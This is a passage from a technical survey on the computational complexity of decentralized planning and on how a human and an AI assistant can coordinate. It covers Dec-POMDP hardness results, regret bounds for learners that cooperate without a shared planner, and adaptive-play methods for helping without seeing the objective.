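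A nondeterministic machine can solve the problem in polynomial memory. It goes through the human's possible histories one branch at a time, guesses an action for each history, adds the resulting probabilities to a table for the human, and erases the branch. It does the same for the assistant, then computes the expected reward from the two tables. It visits each history only once, so it never has to store earlier guesses. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic machine can also solve the problem in polynomial memory. The problem is PSPACE-hard because it becomes a POMDP when one of the agents has nothing to do.

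### When each agent can head for its own goal

Goal-oriented behaviour does not help by itself. Goldman and Zilberstein give the tiling game a goal state that the agents reach only if their tiles fit, and the game remains as hard as before.

However, when transitions and observations are independent, having a goal can make planning much easier. Suppose every action has the same cost and the only goal is to finish both files. Goldman and Zilberstein argue that each agent should take the quickest route to its own half of the goal, which it can find by solving an MDP.

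This argument also requires the quickest route to be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the assistant has ten steps, each costing 1 until the spreadsheet is finished. An untested template finishes it in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ruins it, in which case the assistant incurs the cost of all ten steps. Building the spreadsheet by hand always takes five steps. The template is quicker on average, at 1.9 steps. But if the human is certain to finish their file and the client pays 100 only for both files together, the expected payment minus the assistant's costs is 88.1 with the template and 95 by hand. The quickest-route rule is safe when, for example, every route is certain to finish the task in time.

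Having several possible goals creates another difficulty. For example, the pair might deliver either a short report with a small spreadsheet or a long report with a large one. An assistant that falls behind may want to switch to the small spreadsheet, but it cannot tell the human. Goldman and Zilberstein's algorithm plans separately for each goal and keeps the plan with the highest value. They prove that the algorithm is optimal if neither agent would gain by switching goals in any state it might reach.

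### Small interactions can restore the full difficulty

Allen and Zilberstein found that three other restrictions leave the problem NEXP-complete, even though the agents' tasks look almost separate.

1. Only the rewards are independent. The agents may still affect each other's local states and observations.
2. The rewards are independent and each agent sees its own local state, but some events in one agent's work change the effects of the other's actions. For example, the assistant's analysis may succeed only if the human has already uploaded the data.
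3. Transitions and rewards are independent and each agent sees its own local state, but the actions available to one agent can depend on the other's state.

Their example of the third case is two people who act separately except that they share a rowboat. If one takes it across a stream, the other cannot use it. A file that only one person can edit at a time works the same way. The lock restricts the assistant's choices, and the assistant can also infer from it that the human is working on the file.

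The problem can remain hard even with independent rewards, because one agent's local state can record what the other did. In the tiling game, the agents lose if their tiles clash, so the penalty depends on both agents' tiles. Allen and Zilberstein change the game so that each agent's actions affect the other's local state or available actions. A purely local reward can then penalise the clash.

In the second case, the number of dependencies matters. The hardness proof uses a number that grows in proportion to the number of states. Allen and Zilberstein place the problem in NP if the number of dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states, that means about ten dependencies. They also stress that their results describe the worst case, and that specialised algorithms have solved interesting problems of the second and third kinds.

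### Removing chance

Another restriction leaves the agents free to interact but removes the probabilities from the Dec-POMDP. In *Qualitative Planning under Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Domains*, Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013) use a model that lists only the possible outcomes of each action, and the agents must find a plan that is certain to reach a goal. Planning is still NEXP-complete with two or more agents, so Brafman et al. suggest that the main source of complexity is decentralised action with partial information rather than random effects.

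But an action in their model can still have several outcomes, and the tiling game needs this to give out the addresses one digit at a time. If every action and observation has exactly one outcome, the only uncertainty is about the starting state, and the complexity falls sharply.

*Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) explains that in a deterministic POMDP with a single agent, each starting state leads to exactly one run under a given policy. The policy therefore has to handle at most $|S|$ different beliefs at each step, so its total size is polynomial if the horizon is polynomial. Michael Littman showed in 1996 that deciding whether a polynomial-length policy can avoid all costs in a deterministic POMDP is NP-complete.

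*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) defines the version with several agents but does not give its complexity class. Bonet's counting argument shows that the problem is in NP for two agents and a polynomial horizon. A pair of deterministic policies produces one run for each starting state, so the hint for a "yes" answer can list these runs. An algorithm then checks that each run follows the rules, that an agent with the same history in two runs takes the same action in both, and that the expected reward is high enough. The problem is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete, because the colouring puzzle is deterministic once the starting state fixes both points.

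You et al. warn that the number of joint histories still grows exponentially. That is true of all the histories that some pair of policies could produce, but any one pair produces only a few of them. In one of their largest tests, two robots cross a grid of 25 junctions where any of 14 roads may be blocked. The problem has over ten million states but only $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ starting states, so under a given pair of policies each robot can have at most 16,384 different histories at any step.

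Finding the best pair of policies is still difficult. An exact solver ran out of memory on the smallest road problem with a horizon of ten steps. The paper's method improves one robot's policy at a time by solving a deterministic POMDP for its best response. On the 14-road problem, it earned an average of 873 in 28 minutes, compared with 531 in 69 minutes for an earlier planner that also alternates best responses. Both methods can stop at a pair of policies that neither robot can improve alone, even if a better pair exists.

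Both the actions and the observations need to be deterministic. If the observations are random, the tiling game still works, because the starting state can hold the two digits the game checks and the observations can supply the rest.

A designer can always remove later randomness by drawing every future outcome in advance and storing it in the starting state, but this may make the list of starting states exponentially long. In the office example, ten days of server logs alone would require about a million starting states.

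### Which conditions suit an assistant

We can apply the independence conditions to an assistance game by putting $\theta$ in the human's local state, since only the human sees it. Observation independence then fails in the standard game, because the assistant observes the human's actions. Imposing the condition would stop the assistant from learning what the human wants.

For example, suppose the client wants all figures in either euros or dollars, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The pair earns 1 if both files use the right currency and 0 otherwise. If the assistant never sees the report, it has to guess, and the best expected reward is 1/2. If it could see one figure in the report, the best expected reward would be 1. The problem is in an easier class when the assistant can't see the report, but only because the assistant can no longer learn the goal from the human's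 work, which is what makes the problem an assistance game.

Reward independence fits assistance games no better, because it would require the assistant's local reward not to depend on $\theta$. The assistant would then have no reason to learn about $\theta$.

These conditions are more useful after a briefing. Once the human has stated the currency, the two agents can work on separate files, and the remaining planning problem is in NP. It may be in P if each file has a single known target. The planning problem can also include the briefing, since Goldman and Zilberstein show that the independent problem remains NP-complete when agents can share their observations at a penalty.

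Event-driven models let the assistant learn a little during the task. For example, one action might check whether the human has entered a figure in euros, and others might succeed only if the client wants a particular currency. The problem stays within Allen and Zilberstein's NP case if there are only a few such dependencies, but an assistant that watches everything the human does would need many more.

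Determinism suits assistance better because it doesn't restrict what the players can learn from each other. In the kitchen, the only random event is the initial choice of recipe. With ten recipes and one starting tally, a complete plan is a list of ten runs, one for each recipe, and the human can still signal the recipe through the choice of ingredients. Finding an optimal policy pair is therefore in NP for deterministic games with a polynomial horizon, even if each player sees only part of the world. The standard game remains NP-hard under determinism, since the lunch game is deterministic. The PSPACE-hardness proof for the standard game does not apply, because it uses coin flips to set some variables.

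Fern and colleagues' result on best responses shows that the problem becomes difficult again when people act partly at random. A list of runs also has to include every preference, which is impossible in the Minecraft game.

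## Can human and assistant reach a good joint policy without a shared planner?

A coordinator can compute an optimal policy pair, but the pair only achieves its full value if both players follow their assigned policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can really "program both actors to follow a set coordination policy", and they leave open how two independent players arrive at compatible policies.

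Two players can each follow a policy from an optimal pair and still fail if their policies come from different pairs. Suppose the human wants a sandwich or soup, with equal probability, and presses a left or a right button, and the assistant then makes one of the two meals. Left could mean sandwich and right soup, or the reverse. Either convention is optimal if both players follow it, because the human always gets the right meal. If they follow different conventions, the meal is always wrong. If each player picks a convention by tossing a coin, the meal is right half the time, which is no better than having no buttons. Even two perfect planners who solved this game separately could easily choose different conventions, since nothing in the rules favours either.

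A lucky match is less likely in larger games. With ten recipes and ten buttons, there are 3,628,800 perfect conventions, and players who each pick one independently at random get the right meal one time in ten.

The players can also get stuck with a poor pair of policies that neither can improve alone. If the human always presses left and the assistant always makes a sandwich, they earn only 1/2 on average. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) points out that even players who learn sensibly from experience may settle on such a pair.

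### Learning from many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that two separate learners can nevertheless reach a fixed share of the best possible reward in their game of $T$ rounds, each with a new preference and a single exchange. Their measure, assistance regret, compares the players' earnings with $V^*$, the total for the best fixed pair of policies. If the players earn $r_t$, a reward between 0 and 1, in round $t$, and aim for a share $\alpha$ of $V^*$, their regret is

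$$\alpha V^* - (r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T).$$

The upper bounds use $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, because guaranteeing a larger share of the best fixed pair's reward is computationally intractable even for a single exchange. If that pair would have earned 9,000 and the learners earn 5,000, their regret is $9{,}000\alpha - 5{,}000$, or about 689. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

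In this method, the human imagines a planner that controls both players. Before each round, the planner uses all past preferences to choose a pair of policies, and the human plays the human's policy. The assistant does not know which policy the planner chose for it. Instead, it runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action, so one learns which replies earn the most after the human presses the left button, and another does the same for the right.

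The assistant can learn this way only if each button keeps the same meaning for a while, so the human's algorithm has to be stable. It changes policy only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, partly by reusing the same random numbers whenever it turns fractional weights into a definite policy. The assistant's algorithm has to be adaptive, so that it recovers quickly after each change.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the assistance regret is at most the sum of two parts, apart from a small allowance for the chance that the human switches unusually often. One part is the imagined planner's own regret, which grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The other is the assistant's tracking regret, which is how far it falls short of a benchmark that may change policy whenever the human does. If the human's policy stays constant over each of $p$ stretches, the tracking regret grows like $\sqrt{Tp}$. Since $p$ is about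 $\sqrt{T}$, the total grows like

$$\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. At this rate, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds.

### What a shared code adds

The regret falls to about $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree beforehand on a code that translates strings of human actions into assistant policies. They also jointly draw a random string of actions to use as a signal. Whenever the human's algorithm switches policies, the human plays the signal and then the code for the assistant's new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

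If the human and the assistant have four actions each and play a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 actions and the policy takes four more, so each switch wastes 24 rounds. The probability that the alarm ever appears by accident is at most one in a million.

No learners can beat the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in every game. For example, if the human has only one action and one of two preferences comes up slightly more often, the assistant has to work out from the rewards which preference is more common, and a small bias takes many rounds to detect. Whether the players can reach this rate without a code is an open question.

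The theorems don't show that learning is fast enough to be practical. Suppose each player has four actions and the unspecified constants in the bounds are 1. The $T^{3/4}$ bound then guarantees a positive total reward only after about 240 billion rounds, and the bound with a shared code does so only after about 80 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose, and real learners could do far better than the worst case.

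A shared code is also a form of prior agreement, although it fixes only a language and not the policies. Even without a shared code, the human has to follow a particular kind of algorithm, which plans for both players and seldom changes its plan. The assistant faces weaker requirements. It can use any algorithm with the best possible rate of tracking regret, and it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives.

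Four features of the game make these results possible:

- Each round has a new preference, and the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The assistant therefore learns what the human's actions mean, not a single lasting preference.
- Each round has one exchange, and nothing done in it affects the next. In the kitchen, by contrast, a wasted unit of meat stays on the counter.
- The assistant sees the reward for each reply it gives, as if the human rated every meal. In the standard assistance game, its policy can use only the states and actions.
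- The assistant has no private information, so the human can work out the reward from any pair of policies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions under one fixed preference, and assistants with private information, as problems for future work.

### When preferences react to the players

The guarantee fails if the preference in each round can depend on what happened in earlier ones. A person who tires of whatever the assistant has learned to cook would be one example. In the worst case, an adversary who knows both learning algorithms and sees the whole history picks each preference to cause the most trouble. With $M$ human actions, where $M$ is at least two and smaller than the number of preferences, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games in which any learners have an expected regret of at least

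$$\frac{M-1}{2M+2}\, T.$$

This is $T/6$ with two actions, and it approaches $T/2$ as the number of actions grows.

In the construction, the human's action is only a signal, and the assistant must name the preference. The adversary uses $M+1$ preferences. The best fixed pair can give every preference except the rarest its own signal, so it succeeds in at least $M/(M+1)$ of the rounds.

The learners do worse because they randomise independently. If they had a better than even chance of getting each of the first $M$ preferences right, then for each of these preferences there would have to be a signal that the assistant answers with it more than half the time. No signal can do this for two preferences, so each of the $M$ signals would correspond to a different one of the first $M$ preferences. The assistant would then name the last preference less than half the time, whichever signal the human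 sent. The learners therefore succeed with probability at most 1/2 on some preference, and the adversary picks it. The difference between $M/(M+1)$ and 1/2 gives the bound.

A shared coin that the adversary could not see would help. With three preferences and two buttons, the players could use it each round to agree on which preference to leave out. They would then get each preference right with probability 2/3. If each player tossed its own coin, they would sometimes choose clashing conventions, as in the sandwich-and-soup game.

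This lower bound measures regret against the full value of the best pair, while the upper bounds use 63 per cent of it. With two or three signals, the construction does not rule out reaching 63 per cent, because earning reward in half of the rounds is already enough. With four signals, 63 per cent of the best pair's value is about 0.506 per round, slightly more than the learners can earn. With four or more signals, regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ even by the more lenient measure.

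### Helping without seeing the objective

An assistant can sometimes help without observing rewards. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies an assistant that observes only actions, not the cost that both players want to minimise. In one motivating example, an exoskeleton assists a walker, who adapts to save energy. The exoskeleton can observe the walker's movements but not the effort they take.

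Isa's 2026 poster, also titled *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, sets out the algorithm. If the players' last actions were $x_{k-1}$ and $u_{k-1}$, the helper commits to the rule

$$u = u_{k-1} + \nu_k L_k (x - x_{k-1}),$$

where $L_k$ is a randomly chosen slope and $\nu_k$ controls the strength of the response. The other player then adjusts $x$ for a while to lower the cost. When both actions are single numbers, the rule confines the pair to a line through its last position, and the player who knows the cost finds a better point on that line. The helper then picks a new slope and repeats the process.

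For example, let the cost be $\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 u^2$, and start at $x = 0$ and $u = 0.4$, where the cost is 0.08. If the helper keeps $u$ fixed, the human has no reason to change $x$. If the helper instead copies every change in $x$, the human can reduce $u$ by lowering $x$, and does best at $x = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$. When the helper then holds $u$ at 0.2, the human returns to $x = 0$ and the cost is 0.02. These two steps cut the cost to a quarter of its initial value, even though the helper doesn't know the cost function.

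Isa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the current cost and the minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at each stage. If the other player's adjustments are noisy, the gap shrinks only to a noise floor. A stronger response by the helper shrinks the gap faster but raises this floor.

The proof assumes that the cost $f$ is smooth and satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

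$$\tfrac12 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(f - f^*)$$

for some $\mu > 0$, where $f^*$ is the minimum. The cost therefore has a slope everywhere except at its minimum, so there are no poor resting places like the convention of always making a sandwich. A third assumption, subspace alignment, concerns the directions in which the helper lets the pair move. The example shows why some such condition is needed, since a helper that always kept $u$ fixed would never get below 0.08.

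Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested an earlier version on 140 people recruited online. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible, while the machine controlled a second input. The circle's radius showed the cost, which the machine did not use. In the simplest experiment, 80 people each completed ten iterations of two ten-second trials. The machine's estimates converged on the minimum from all eight starting points, closely matching results from a simulated human who always responded perfectly. However, the experimenters chose the cost, displayed it continuously and screened out people who failed repeated attention checks. A walker's sense of effort may be a much less precise guide than the displayed circle.

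This approach avoids having to choose a convention because the human does not need to signal anything. The approach requires actions that can vary continuously, a cost that stays the same, and enough time for the human to adapt to each rule. The sandwich-and-soup game has no gradient to follow, and its preference can change before the players have made any progress. Another approach is to infer the missing objective. Zhang et al., in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, estimate the reward from a partner's behaviour and prove that learning with this estimate can converge to an optimal policy for working with that partner.

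### Partners who learn in their own way

Each guarantee so far depends on an assumption about how the human adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that some such assumption is necessary. In their game, Alice and Bob each choose one of $N$ actions in every round and earn 1 if they match. Alice knows the rewards but not how Bob learns.

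Some partners are impossible for obvious reasons, such as a Bob who punishes one wrong move forever. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude these. They require that if Alice ever commits to an action for good, her long-run average reward does not depend on what happened before. Even so, for any learning algorithm that Alice might use and any $N \ge 3$, there is a Bob against whom her average reward falls short of the best fixed action by at least

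$$\frac12 \left( \frac{N-2}{N} \right)^2,$$

or by an amount as close to this as one likes. The shortfall is about 0.06 per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 1/2.

Bob can cause this by steadily increasing how long Alice must stick to an action before he responds. A simple learner can behave similarly. If Bob responds to whatever Alice has done most often, and she has played left 1,000 times, she must play right more than 1,000 times before he switches. After a short trial, Alice would wrongly conclude that playing right never works. Bob's strategy in the theorem is designed to defeat one particular algorithm, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary partners are this difficult. If some fixed trial length is always enough to judge an action, existing algorithms can match the best fixed action in the long run.

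An assistant could also prepare by watching other people cooperate. Loftin and colleagues study populations whose members learn sensibly against anyone and cooperate well with one another. These properties alone do not let an outsider join in, because members may recognise each other by an arbitrary handshake. If each player has four actions and a handshake lasts three moves, there are 4,096 possible exchanges. An outsider who has seen none fails 98 per cent of the time, and one who has seen half still fails 49 per cent.

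Their solution is to imitate a member of the population at first, then commit to a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response. The data needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole game. With four actions, the main factor in the bound on data is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for ten steps of imitation and about $4 \times 10^{121}$ for imitating a whole 100-step game.

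Even the smaller number is far larger than any realistic set of observations. The method also assumes that the observer knows the private type of everyone it watched, and that each player knows its own rewards. An assistant that does not know $\theta$ violates the second assumption, so the bound does not apply directly to assistance games.
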